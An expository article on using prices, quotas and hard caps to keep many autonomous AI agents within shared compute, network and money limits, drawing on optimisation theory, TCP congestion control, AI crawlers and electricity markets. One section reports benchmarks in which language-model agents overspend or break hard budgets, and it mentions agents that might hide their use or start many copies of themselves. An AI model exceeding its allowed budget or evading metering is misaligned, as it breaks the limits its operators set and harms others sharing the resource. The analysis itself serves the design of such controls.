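# Price signals for keeping populations of autonomous AI agents within shared resource limits

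## How a resource limit is turned into a price

Price coordination is a way to keep the combined demand of many independent users within what a shared resource can supply. An operator sets a price for the resource, raises it when total use is too high and lowers it when capacity is idle. Each user decides how much to use at that price. Electricity grids, toll roads and, in a looser form, the Internet work partly this way. The same method could help manage AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model (usually a large language model) chooses actions toward a goal that a person or company has set. These agents use processors, memory, network links and money, and many of them may draw on the same supply at once.

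The capacity limit of a resource is the most that all users together may use in a given period. An agent working for one user normally cannot see this limit. If the agent can finish sooner by running ten searches in parallel, it is sensible to do so, and just as sensible for ten thousand other agents to do the same in the same minute. Total use then exceeds the limit, which is called a capacity violation, even though no agent did anything its user would object to. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of this in cloud computing, where customers who share a pool of memory on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) each hold on to more than they need and so lengthen everyone else's queue.

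### Proposals for markets among AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, make the fullest case for markets as a remedy. They expect AI agents to begin trading with one another faster than humans can follow, and would rather design that economy than let it appear by accident. Their central proposal adapts an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, proprietary datasets and priority slots for running tasks. The bids set the prices. The aim is that no user would prefer another user's bundle of resources and leftover currency to their own.

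They also sketch "mission economies", markets whose rewards steer agents toward a publicly chosen goal such as slowing climate change, and local currencies that communities could tie to a shared pool of computing power. They acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same money, and that people without an agent are not represented in the auction. Automated traders have also destabilised markets, as in the 2010 "flash crash" of US share prices. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want automated overseers that can freeze an account or a transaction, with human reviewers for the hardest cases. They recommend starting with small supervised pilots, for example on a university campus's energy grid.

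The paper outlines a research programme and does not test the auction. It also does not specify an auction rule, which leaves open how the price would settle. Optimisation theory has a standard answer to that question.

### Splitting one problem into many

Suppose agent i gets a value Uᵢ(xᵢ), measured in money, from using xᵢ units of the resource. With n agents and a capacity limit C, the operator would like to

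maximise U₁(x₁) + … + Uₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ C.

Solving this directly would require the operator to know every agent's value function. Only the capacity limit ties the agents together, though, and a device called the Lagrangian (after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange) replaces that limit with a charge of p for each unit used:

L = U₁(x₁) + … + Uₙ(xₙ) − p × (x₁ + … + xₙ − C).

Regrouping the terms gives

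L = [U₁(x₁) − p x₁] + … + [Uₙ(xₙ) − p xₙ] + pC.

Each bracket now contains only one agent's use, and no agent's choice affects the last term, so at a given p each agent can decide alone. It picks the amount that maximizes its own value minus its own bill. If these choices add up to exactly C, they also maximize the group's total value within the limit. Any allocation within the limit that had a higher total value would also have a higher L, but the agents' choices already maximize L.

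The p at which this happens is the dual price, or shadow price. It equals the value that one more unit of capacity would add, so it also indicates whether more capacity is worth buying. When capacity is plentiful, the dual price is zero.

Agrawal, Boyd and colleagues applied this to shared computing hardware in *Allocation of Fungible Resources via a Fast, Scalable Price Discovery Method* (2021). Their "agents" are computing jobs that can each run on several types of processor at different speeds, and each processor type has its own limit and price. With a million jobs and four processor types, their program found near-optimal prices in 3.9 seconds on an ordinary desktop chip, while a commercial solver took 300 seconds but reached a higher accuracy. However, the program had access to every job's value function and could use all of them before any job ran, and independent AI agents do not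 provide that access.

The price also need not involve a payment. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply-chain system at Amazon in which a planner broadcasts a cost for warehouse intake capacity to the software that orders each product, and that software subtracts the cost from its objective.

### How the price finds its level

An operator who does not know the agents' values can still search for the dual price by trial and error. The usual price update rule is

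new price = max(0, old price + step × (total use − C)).

If the agents together use too much, the price rises in proportion to the excess. If they leave capacity unused, the price falls, but never below zero. The operator picks the step size, which sets how strongly the price reacts. In *Distributed Resource Allocation Using One-Way Communication with Applications to Power Networks*, Magnússon, Enyioha and colleagues (2016) show that the operator only needs to broadcast a single price and read total use from a meter. The agents don't have to report anything about themselves.

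In a small example of the rule, two agents share a capacity of C = 4 units. The first values x units at 6 ln(1+x) and the second at 3 ln(1+x), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The first agent adds units until the next one is worth only its price p, which happens when 6/(1+x) = p, so it uses 6/p − 1 units. The second uses 3/p − 1. Together they use 9/p − 2, which equals the capacity of 4 when p = 1.5. At that price, the first agent uses 3 units and the second uses 1.

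If the operator starts at a price of 1, the agents ask for 5 and 2 units, 3 more in total than the resource can supply. What happens next depends on the step size the operator uses to adjust the price.

| Period | Price, step 0.1 | Total use | Price, step 0.6 | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 4.92 | 2.80 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 4.46 | 1.13 | 5.97 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 4.26 | 2.31 | 1.89 |
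| 5 | 1.46 | 4.15 | 1.05 | 6.59 |
| 6 | 1.48 | 4.09 | 2.60 | 1.46 |

With a step of 0.1 the price converges to 1.5, but with a step of 0.6 it alternates permanently between about 1.07 and 2.53, and total use alternates between 6.45 and 1.55. Average use is then exactly 4, which equals the limit, so an operator who looked only at the average would not notice that the agents exceed the limit by 61 percent in every second period.

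Whether the price settles depends on the step size and the price response, which is the amount by which use changes when the price changes. Near the solution, total demand in the example falls by 4 units for each unit of price (the slope of 9/p − 2 at p = 1.5 is −4). If the price is too high by a small gap, unused capacity is 4 times that gap, and the rule lowers the price by step × 4 × gap. The next gap is therefore (1 − 4 × step) times the old one. A step of 0.1 shrinks the gap to 0.6 of its size each period. A step of 0.6 multiplies it by −1.4, so the price overshoots the target and ends up further away on the other side. The gap shrinks toward zero only if the step is below 0.5.

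This matters for large populations because agents' responses to price add up. With a thousand copies of each agent and a capacity of 4,000, demand falls by 4,000 units per unit of price, and the step must be below 0.0005. Magnússon and colleagues prove a similar general bound, in which the safe step is inversely proportional to the number of agents. If an operator tunes the rule for today's population and the population then triples, a stable price may begin to swing. The same can happen if the agents become more responsive, or if many of them switch to one model and so react to the price in the same way at the same time. Such a synchronised response gives the steepest total demand.

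### What the method takes for granted

The derivation assumed diminishing returns, and it can fail without them. Suppose 4 units are available and two agents each need 3 units to do a job worth 6, with no value from a smaller amount. Below a price of 2 per unit, both want their 3 units and would use 6 in total. Above 2, neither wants any. At exactly 2, each is indifferent, and the price doesn't determine which should go ahead. Many computing jobs are all-or-nothing in this way, since a program that needs eight processors may not run on five. *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (2019) gives the exact condition: prices can enforce a capacity limit only when the original problem and its priced version have the same optimal value. *Multiple-response agents* (2025) adds that, in practice, even exact prices may fail to bring total use within the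 limit unless the agents' problems have suitable curvature. It proposes that each agent return several acceptable answers to a price, so that the operator can pick a combination that fits.

Complements are resources worth much more together than apart, such as a processor and the data link that feeds it. They cause a different problem, because they can keep prices from ever settling. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gives the classic demonstration, with three traders and three goods. The first trader owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, with no use for either alone. The second likewise owns good 2 and wants 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants 3 and 1. Each price rises in proportion to the excess demand for its good. Supply meets demand only when all three prices are equal, and they never become equal unless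 they start that way. The proof relies on two quantities that stay fixed as the prices move, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal, so prices that start with a smaller product keep it and circle the solution without approaching it.

*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) tested Scarf's example in laboratory markets with human traders, and average prices orbited in the direction the model predicts. But Kumar and Shubik (2004) found in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* that an equilibrium unstable under one price adjustment rule can be stable under another, so the instability depends partly on the rule. Scarf also noted that prices settle when all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price increases demand for the others.

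How far this threatens a market among AI agents depends on where the agents' money comes from. Scarf's traders get their income from what they sell, so every price change also changes what they can afford. Agents that spend an outside budget and weigh resources against money do not have this feedback. If returns diminish, adjusting prices in steps that shrink over time brings them to the right level, even for resources used in pairs. Agents that earn their currency by selling spare processor time or data to one another, the sort of trade Tomašev and colleagues envisage, are much closer to Scarf's case.

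The agents must also be price-takers, meaning they ignore their own effect on the price. This assumption is unrealistic in the two-agent example, because the first agent takes three quarters of the capacity. A strategic agent of that size would have an incentive to hold back some demand, because doing so lowers the price of everything it still buys.

The rule depends on accurate and timely metering. The operator must know total use to set the price and each agent's use to charge for it, and an agent that can hide its use avoids the charge. Delayed readings make the price overshoot. If the operator in the example sets each price from the total one period earlier, the largest stable step falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the price keeps rising after the agents have cut back.

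### Agents that do not count the cost

This assumes that an agent subtracts the bill from the value of what it gets. A person spending their own money does so without being told, but an agent instructed only to finish its task, with someone else's money, has no such term in its objective. Suppose the first agent in the example ignores the price and always uses 5 units. Total use can then never fall to 4, so the price rises every period. When it reaches 3, the second agent, the only one that responds to the price, gives up its last unit. The price keeps rising because the first agent exceeds the limit alone. That agent is finally stopped by an empty account or a hard cap, which is a limit that the operator enforces by refusing or cutting off use, whatever the user would pay.

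Tests of language models suggest that this difficulty is real. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks, each with a budget and a stated price for every action, such as 18 units for a local keyword search and 260 for a deep research tool. One test raised the budget for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from below the cost of the expensive route to well above it, but the share of tasks on which the model took that route rose only from 0 to 3 percent. By contrast, two other models overspent on questions that a cheap search could answer. Anthropic's Sonnet exceeded the budget in 74 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99 percent. This is indirect evidence about how agents respond to prices, because the prices stayed fixed, and newer models have since replaced these ones. Still, an agent that barely responds to its budget seems unlikely to respond precisely to a price.

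Part of the problem is that models misjudge how much of a resource a task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five leading models at each turn of a task and asked how much more they would need to finish. In all twenty combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. They could also answer that a task was impossible, but in attempts that ended in failure, more than 70 percent of their answers still treated the task as feasible after 60 percent of the budget had been used. An agent that underestimates what it still needs will keep buying at prices it should refuse.

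Telling an agent about costs may not keep it within budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents in a test with priced tools often broke hard budgets, even when their instructions included feedback about costs. Building the cost into the decision is more promising. Lin and colleagues found that halting an agent once it judged its task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The ordering software that Wang and colleagues describe goes further by including the broadcast cost in the quantity it maximises.

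### Prices or fixed quantities

An operator could give each agent a quota instead of setting a price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman set out when quotas are the better choice. He observed that the two methods are equivalent when the operator has full information. In the example, announcing a price of 1.5 produces the same result as assigning quotas of 3 and 1. The results differ when the operator is unsure of the agents' demand.

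Suppose the second agent's task doubles in value to 6 ln(1+x) without the operator knowing. At a price of 1.5, each agent takes 3 units, so total use is 6 on a resource that can supply 4. The quotas keep total use at 4, but the second agent gets only 1 unit when an even split would be best, so the total value is about 5 percent lower than it could be. The price is the better instrument if total use of 6 only makes jobs run a little slower, but the quotas are better if it crashes the system.

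Weitzman's formula makes the comparison exact. The regulator in his model wants producers to supply some good, and the good may be an absence, such as clean air in place of pollution. For a shared resource it would be capacity left free. Let k be the curvature of the producers' cost (how fast the cost of one more unit rises), b the curvature of the benefit to everyone (negative, since benefits level off), and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is then approximately

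σ² × (b + k) / (2k²).

Setting a price works better than setting a quantity when costs curve more than benefits, and worse when benefits curve more. Near a hard physical limit, the benefit of free capacity curves very sharply because using up the last few free units causes an overload, and this favours setting quantities. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would find the cheapest planes but might bring out too few, and he thinks ordering the flights is undoubtedly better. He also remarks that companies almost never use prices to allocate resources among their own divisions, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning.

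A price automatically shifts work to whichever producers can do it most cheaply, and Weitzman shows that this advantage grows with the number of producers if their costs are independent. If their costs move together, the group behaves like a single producer and the gain disappears. A large population of agents could therefore get little of this benefit if they are built on a few similar models and their needs rise at the same moments.

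Weitzman's comparison applies while an instruction stays in force, and he concedes that it no longer matters if the regulator can adjust continually and everyone responds at once. Software comes closer to those conditions than factories do. Changing the price every second instead of every month shortens the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it. In the table above, total use exceeds the limit in all six periods under the well-behaved price with a step of 0.1, because the price starts too low and the agents act on each price as it adjusts.

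The operator can avoid this in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to settle the price before anyone uses anything, by asking the agents how much they would take at a series of trial prices. *A Safe First-Order Method for Pricing-Based Resource Allocation in Safety-Critical Networks* (2023) likens most existing methods to such negotiations, because their answers are fit to use only once the search is nearly finished. Another is to start from a price that is certain to be too high and lower it slowly. Magnússon and colleagues prove that with a small enough step this keeps total use within capacity in every period. Starting from a price of 3 with a step of 0.1, the two agents in the example together use 1 unit, then 1.33, then 1.70, and approach 4 from below, leaving most of the capacity idle in the meantime. Turan and Alizadeh (2022), in *Safe Dual Gradient Method for Network Utility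 Maximization Problems*, aim at a limit somewhat below the real one, narrow that safety margin over time, and use different step sizes for raising and lowering the price. All these guarantees assume that agents respond to the price as the model describes. If some do not, only a hard cap keeps total use within the limit.

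## Internet congestion control and charges for AI crawlers

The Internet keeps a very large number of independent senders within the limits of its links, mostly without controlling them centrally or charging them. Software on the sending computer splits a file into packets, and routers pass the packets from link to link toward the receiver. When packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a queue called the buffer. Once the buffer is full, the router discards any more packets that arrive. Each link's capacity is therefore a hard cap on its traffic, but in 1986 it became clear that this cap alone could leave a network almost useless.

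### The collapse of 1986 and the rule that followed

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the problem to the way computers implemented the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which governs how two machines exchange data reliably. Under TCP, the receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender repeats any packet whose acknowledgement is overdue. On a crowded network, many of those packets were only late. The repeats added to the crowding, which delayed more packets and caused more repeats. The links stayed busy, but duplicates took up much of their capacity.

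Jacobson and Karels improved the timer senders use to tell when a packet is overdue and added a rule for how much to send. Each sender keeps a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. The sender adds one packet to the window after every round trip without a loss, and halves the window when a packet goes missing. The cuts are larger than the increases because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover.

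In a test of the rule, four computers each sent a megabyte over the same link, which could carry 25 kilobytes per second. With the old software, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second and another got 0.5. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the link ran at its full rate. The shares were still unequal, with two transfers getting 8 kilobytes per second and two getting 4.5, because some receiving machines ran older software that acknowledged packets late.

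A small example shows why the rule tends to even out the shares. Two senders, starting at rates of 8 and 1, use a link with a capacity of 10 units. Each adds 1 unit per round, and both halve their rates after any round in which the total exceeds 10 and data is lost. Their rates are 9 and 2 at the first loss, 7.5 and 4 at the second, and 6.75 and 5 at the third. Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both halves the gap. Eventually each sender cycles through rates of 3, 4, 5 and 6.

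In that final cycle, the total exceeds capacity by 20 percent in one round out of four. A real router's buffer can hold some of the excess, but the senders still detect the limit only by exceeding it. This is tolerable because losing a packet does little harm and the sender can resend it.

### Packet loss as a price

The interpretation of all this as a price came ten years later. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that rules of this general kind lead a whole network toward the solution of an optimisation problem. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, restates the model. Each link sends congestion signals, by dropping or marking packets, and sends more of them as its traffic grows. A sender with rate x then adjusts according to

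change in x = κ × (w − x × path price),

where the path price is the sum of the signal rates of all the links the sender uses, w is a weight that sets how strongly the sender pushes for more, and κ is the speed of adjustment. The first term raises the rate steadily, and the second lowers it in proportion to the congestion signals that come back. The rate stops changing when x = w / path price. The sender behaves as if it had w to spend every second and bought as much capacity as that would buy.

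Suppose that two links in a row can each carry 10 units. Sender A uses both, B uses only the first and C uses only the second, and all three have the same weight. The two links end up with the same price, so A's total price is twice that of B or C, and A gets 3⅓ units, half the 6⅔ that B and C each get. This split maximises the sum of the logarithms of the three rates, even though the senders have no information about how many others there are and the links have none about where their traffic goes next.

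Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control*, work directly with the dual prices. Each link applies the price update rule using only the total traffic that crosses it. Each sender adds up the prices along its path and responds to the sum as it would to a single price. Low and Lapsley prove that the sending rates approach the network-wide optimum if the step is small enough. This holds even when links and senders update at different times and use old information, as long as the gaps between updates have an upper bound.

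A router's queue follows much the same rule without anyone programming it. In each period, the queue changes by the arrivals minus what the link can carry, but it cannot fall below zero. Queueing delay can therefore also serve as a price, which senders can measure by timing their packets.

Real TCP fits this picture with some distortions. Kelly derives its price response: a sender with round-trip time T (in seconds), losing a share p of its packets, settles at a rate of about

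(1/T) × √(2(1 − p)/p) packets per second.

With a round trip of a tenth of a second, a loss rate of 0.5 percent gives about 200 packets per second, and a loss rate of 2 percent gives about 99. When losses are rare, a user who values a rate x at −2/(T²x), where T is the round-trip time, would choose the same rates. That function follows from the halving rule, not from users' preferences, so a video call and an overnight backup with equal round-trip times have the same claim on a link.

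The formula also gives faster downloads over shorter round trips, which can lead users to choose more congested routes. Kelly compares two caches (stores of copied files) from which a user could download. The nearer one lies behind two short, congested links, and the other behind one short, congested link and a long, empty one. If the round trip on the long link is more than about 2.5 times that on a short one, the download is faster from the nearer cache, even though it uses twice as many congested links.

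### Senders that take more than their share

Nobody pays these prices. In Kelly's model, the weight w can be a willingness to pay or a number that cooperative users adopt, and on the Internet software developers have in effect chosen it. A sender that ignores packet loss is not charged. If one of the two senders in the first example ignored losses and held its rate at 8, the other would be left with roughly 2. A sender can gain a similar advantage while following TCP exactly, by opening several connections at once. If it opens four and its rival opens one, each connection gets about a fifth of the link, so the sender gets about 80 percent.

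*Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of popular services over a shared link and compared each service's speed with its fair share, which is half the link, or more if the other service can't use its half. The losing service got 72 percent of its fair share on average. The file-sharing service Mega, which uses five connections at once, was the hardest to share with. On a link of 50 megabits per second, services competing with Mega averaged 63 percent of their fair share, and one got only 16 percent.

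An aggressive algorithm can have the same effect. Most senders use loss-based algorithms, most commonly Cubic. Google introduced BBR as an alternative in 2016. BBR estimates the path's capacity and tries to send at that rate, and its first version barely responded to packet loss. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, confirmed that this version takes more than its share where buffers are small and less where they are large. Its share also barely depends on how many loss-based senders it competes with, so a single BBR connection can keep a large part of a link while ten others divide the rest.

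Google has since revised BBR twice. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all Google sites use the third version as of 2025. It found this version much fairer to Cubic than the first, though not in all network conditions. With small buffers, Sarpkaya and colleagues measured nearly fair sharing, whereas earlier tests had found that the third version dominates. They suspect that round-trip times explain the difference, since Cubic takes longer to recover from a loss on a long path. A service's effect on other traffic also depends on more than its algorithm. YouTube uses BBR, but Philip and colleagues found it among the least disruptive to other traffic of the services they tested, probably in part because a video needs a limited amount of data.

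The unfairness in these tests is serious for anyone sharing a link with Mega, but it is much less severe than the congestion collapse of 1986. Most of the aggressive senders still slow down eventually, and their operators want the data to arrive.

### Better signals and stronger routers

Engineers have responded in two ways. The first is to improve the signal. A router can mark a packet instead of dropping it, which avoids wasting the capacity the packet has already used on earlier links. A newer design called L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss and Scalable Throughput) marks packets as soon as a queue begins to form, so senders can make small, frequent corrections. However, senders can still ignore a better signal, and those that follow it may respond in different ways. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024), in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, found that with marking turned on, a single connection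 using the third version of BBR could take more than 99 percent of the capacity of a link it shared with five Cubic connections. Ware and colleagues also report problems with new L4S deployments.

The other response is to have the router divide the capacity. Jacobson and Karels had already concluded that senders could keep a network within its capacity but could not ensure fair shares, because only the router has information about all the traffic passing through it. Under fair queueing, the router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves the queues in turn, so a sender that floods the link fills its own queue and loses its own packets.

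Fair queueing by connection still gives a sender more bandwidth for opening more connections, so the router has to identify which connections belong to the same user. Ferragut and Paganini (2014), in *Network Resource Allocation for Users With Multiple Connections*, propose that users limit their number of connections according to the congestion price, but this method again relies on users to cooperate. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) observes that senders increasingly disregard the convention of behaving like TCP, and proposes dividing bandwidth according to the commercial arrangements between networks, regardless of the algorithm a sender uses. The evidence for this proposal so far comes from simulations and emulated networks.

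### AI crawlers and the cost of a page

Crawlers are programs that download web pages in bulk. AI companies use them to collect training data and to answer users' questions. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, grew by 50 percent from January 2024 to early 2025. The article attributes the growth mainly to these crawlers.

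The load that crawlers place on a site depends on which pages they request as well as on the volume of data. Wikimedia's five caching centres keep copies of popular pages close to readers, according to its slides for an Internet standards meeting. Most people request those pages, which the caches can serve with few resources. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads, so the caches pass more of their requests on to the two main data centres. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025) reports that bots account for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. By those figures, a page view by a bot causes about three and a half times as much of this traffic as one by a person.

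A crawler can do this while following TCP perfectly. TCP responds to crowded links, but the scarce resources here are the website's processors and databases, and packet loss is a poor measure of how busy those are. In Kelly's model, the path price would therefore omit these resources, even though they have the highest price on the path.

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, so a website needs another way to stop a crawler that ignores the file. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, studied the online collections of cultural institutions and found that bots had disrupted many of them, often with sudden bursts of traffic. Only some of the bots identified themselves, and most institutions noticed the traffic only once it affected their service. Wikimedia's engineers repeatedly have to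 block crawlers to keep the site working for readers.

Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, announced pay per crawl in July 2025, at first as a private trial. A website's owner sets one price per request for the whole site and can let chosen crawlers in free or block them. A participating crawler registers a cryptographic key with Cloudflare and signs each request, so that no other program can pose as it. The crawler can state the most it will pay in its first request. If it requests a page without offering to pay, it receives the web's standard "payment required" code (402) along with the price, and it can then repeat the request and accept that price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner, and it refuses pages to crawlers that have no billing account.

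Unlike a dual price, this charge stays the same whether the servers are idle or close to failing, and the owner may set it to earn money from the content without considering capacity. It could reduce the load by making crawlers choose their pages more carefully, but it can't keep total requests below a particular number, so the website still needs a hard cap, such as a maximum number of requests per minute. A crawler that disguises itself as an ordinary browser also avoids the charge unless Cloudflare detects it.

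TCP did not need bills or identity checks because a few operating system makers wrote the software and most users had no reason to change it. Similarly, a company that runs many AI agents on its own platform could have the platform slow their requests when a service shows signs of overload. An agent that writes its own network code, or starts fifty copies of itself to finish sooner, is in a position more like Mega's. To limit such an agent, a router or website must be able to attribute all its connections to one owner and reject the excess, and rejecting a request must use fewer resources than answering it.

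## Electricity prices that keep grids within their limits

An electricity grid has less room for error than the Internet, where senders can resend lost packets. On a grid, supply must match demand at every moment, and a line that carries too much power overheats. Many grid operators therefore calculate a separate price, called the locational marginal price, for each place on the network. A tutorial from PSERC (2025), a power-systems research centre run by American universities, defines this price as the operator's cost of delivering one more megawatt to that place.

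### Two places and one line

Suppose place A has plenty of power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Place B needs 150 megawatts (MW) and has its own power at $50 per MWh, and the line from A to B can carry 100 MW. The cheapest plan is to fill the line from A and produce the other 50 MW at B, which costs 100 × $20 + 50 × $50 = $4,500 an hour. Because the line is full, supplying one more megawatt would cost $20 an hour at A and $50 at B, so those are the two prices per MWh. The line's dual price is the difference, $30. If the line could carry 101 MW, one megawatt from A would replace one from B and save $30 an hour. If it could carry more than 150 MW, the price would be $20 in both places and the line's dual price would be zero.

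Customers at B pay 150 × $50 = $7,500 an hour, while the generators receive $4,500. The other $3,000 is the line's dual price multiplied by the 100 MW it carries.

These prices would not protect the line by themselves. At $20, the generators at A just cover their costs whether they produce 100 MW or 200, so the price gives them no reason to stop at 100, and the operator has to tell them to. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, takes offers from producers and bids from buyers and computes the cheapest schedule that keeps the network within its limits. The same calculation produces the prices. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) explains that they are the dual variables of the operator's optimisation problem.

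Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Locational Marginal Pricing* gives an example from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The cheapest plan for supplying 900 MW to three cities would push one line above its thermal limit, so the operator has to draw up a new schedule that respects the limit. Grid operators solve this problem centrally, much as Agrawal and colleagues did for computing jobs, but they use producers' offers instead of the jobs' value functions. Operators use the resulting prices to settle bills and to give generators a financial reason to follow their instructions. According to PJM's *LMP Supports Competitive Wholesale Power Markets*, the prices also help investors decide where to build.

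Most households pay a fixed rate instead of these prices. If they did pay these prices, their appliances would be a large population of small, independent users, which is more like a population of AI agents than a few hundred power plants are.

### Thermostats that bid

From early 2006 to March 2007, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran a market in which household devices bid for electricity automatically. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes the 112 homes that took part, most of them on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, where a growing population was straining the transmission lines. The laboratory divided the homes into four groups. One had a fixed price, one had a time-of-use price that was higher in set peak hours, one had a real-time price that changed every five minutes, and one was a control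 group. Of the homes, only the real-time group, 28 percent of the total, bid in the market, along with five municipal water pumps, a laboratory building and some backup generators.

A thermostat in cooling mode calculated its bid from the temperature of the house:

bid = average price + k × σ × (T − T_set) / (T_max − T_set).

Here T is the current temperature, T_set the one the owner prefers and T_max the highest the owner will accept. The average price and its standard deviation σ come from the previous 24 hours. The factor k sets how strongly the bid rises as the house warms up. Owners only picked a preferred temperature and a comfort setting, and the software translated the comfort setting into k and T_max.

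Suppose the average price is $75 per MWh, σ is $25, k is 2, and the owner prefers 72°F but will accept 78°F. At 75°F, the thermostat bids 75 + 2 × 25 × 3/6 = $100. The air conditioner runs if the market price is below $100. If the price is higher, the house warms up and the thermostat raises its next bid, so the homes in greatest need are cooled first and the others later.

Every five minutes, a central computer ranked the bids from high to low and the supply offers from low to high, and set the price where supply and demand crossed. Demand that could not respond to price, such as lights and refrigerators, entered the market at $9,999 per MWh. The cheapest supply was power imported over the feeder, the local line that serves a neighbourhood, at roughly the wholesale price. Once imports reached the feeder's capacity, further supply had to come from local generators at higher prices.

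The laboratory set this limit at 1,500 kilowatts (kW) during the summer of 2006, which was more than the users ever needed. It then lowered the limit to 500 kW until 8 December and raised it to 750 kW for the rest of the winter. Imports stayed within the limit in all but one of more than 100,000 five-minute intervals, when the feeder supplied 520 kW against a limit of 500 kW. In that interval, the demand that could not respond to price exceeded all the supply on offer, so the price rose to $9,999 without reducing consumption.

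This is a very good record, but the conditions were easier than on a real feeder. The devices were on different lines, and the computer added up their loads as if they shared one. When the limit was 500 kW, total supply reached 901 kW. Generators made up the difference, and all of them were simulated except one 30-kW turbine. On average, only 55 to 80 percent of the expected meter readings arrived, depending on the group, and the computer left out any home whose meter had not reported in the last five minutes. On a real line, the power those homes used would still have counted toward the limit.

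The devices did respond, however. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that this response lowered peak load by up to 20 percent under the 500-kW limit and about 5 percent under the 750-kW limit. The response weakened during severe weather in early December, when fewer homes were warm enough to delay heating. After the laboratory relaxed the limit that week, demand stayed above normal for nearly half a day as the heating systems caught up.

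To give households a financial reason to respond to prices, the laboratory credited each one with a monthly balance, deducted the cost of its electricity and let it keep the rest. Compared with the control group, real-time homes saved 27 percent on average, time-of-use homes 30 percent and fixed-price homes 2 percent. The real-time homes used as much electricity as the control group, about 47 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day through December, so their savings seem to have come from using it at cheaper times. The time-of-use homes used only 39 kWh. Households therefore did about as well under the simpler time-of-use tariff as in the five-minute market. But the time-of-use tariff cannot respond to the state of the feeder, and electric cars have made this a more serious problem.

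### Cars that all charge at once

During an early study of electric cars in San Diego, electricity was cheapest from midnight to 5 a.m. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that charging rose sharply after midnight, and that the cars' demand peaked at over a megawatt at 1:30 a.m. on a typical weekday. In *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, Rowland finds the same pattern in smart-meter data from the Energy Systems Catapult, a British research organisation. Among groups of homes that all have electric cars, the overnight peak is about four times the early evening peak, with a spike at 12:30 a.m. Most of these households charge only two or three times a week, so the peak could be much higher on a night when everyone plugs in, such as before a holiday weekend.

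These measurements do not show how much of the peak the tariff caused, because many people would charge overnight anyway. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that tested this on 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. One group received 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. or from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which cut the price of charging by about 19 percent. A second group received the same reward at all hours but let an app decide when each car charged, as long as it was ready by the owner's departure time. A third group received nothing.

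In their experiment, Bailey and colleagues studied the transformers at the end of the network, which often serve fewer than a dozen homes. Few neighbourhoods have ten electric cars yet, so the researchers assigned cars to simulated transformers in groups of ten, added typical household demand, and drew a capacity between 12 and 24 kW for each day.

| | Cheap-hours reward | App-controlled charging |
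|---|---|---|
| Use above capacity in peak hours | down 70% | down 66% |
| Use above capacity in off-peak hours | up 133% | no significant change |
| Highest demand on a transformer, compared with the unpaid group | up 24% | down 17% |

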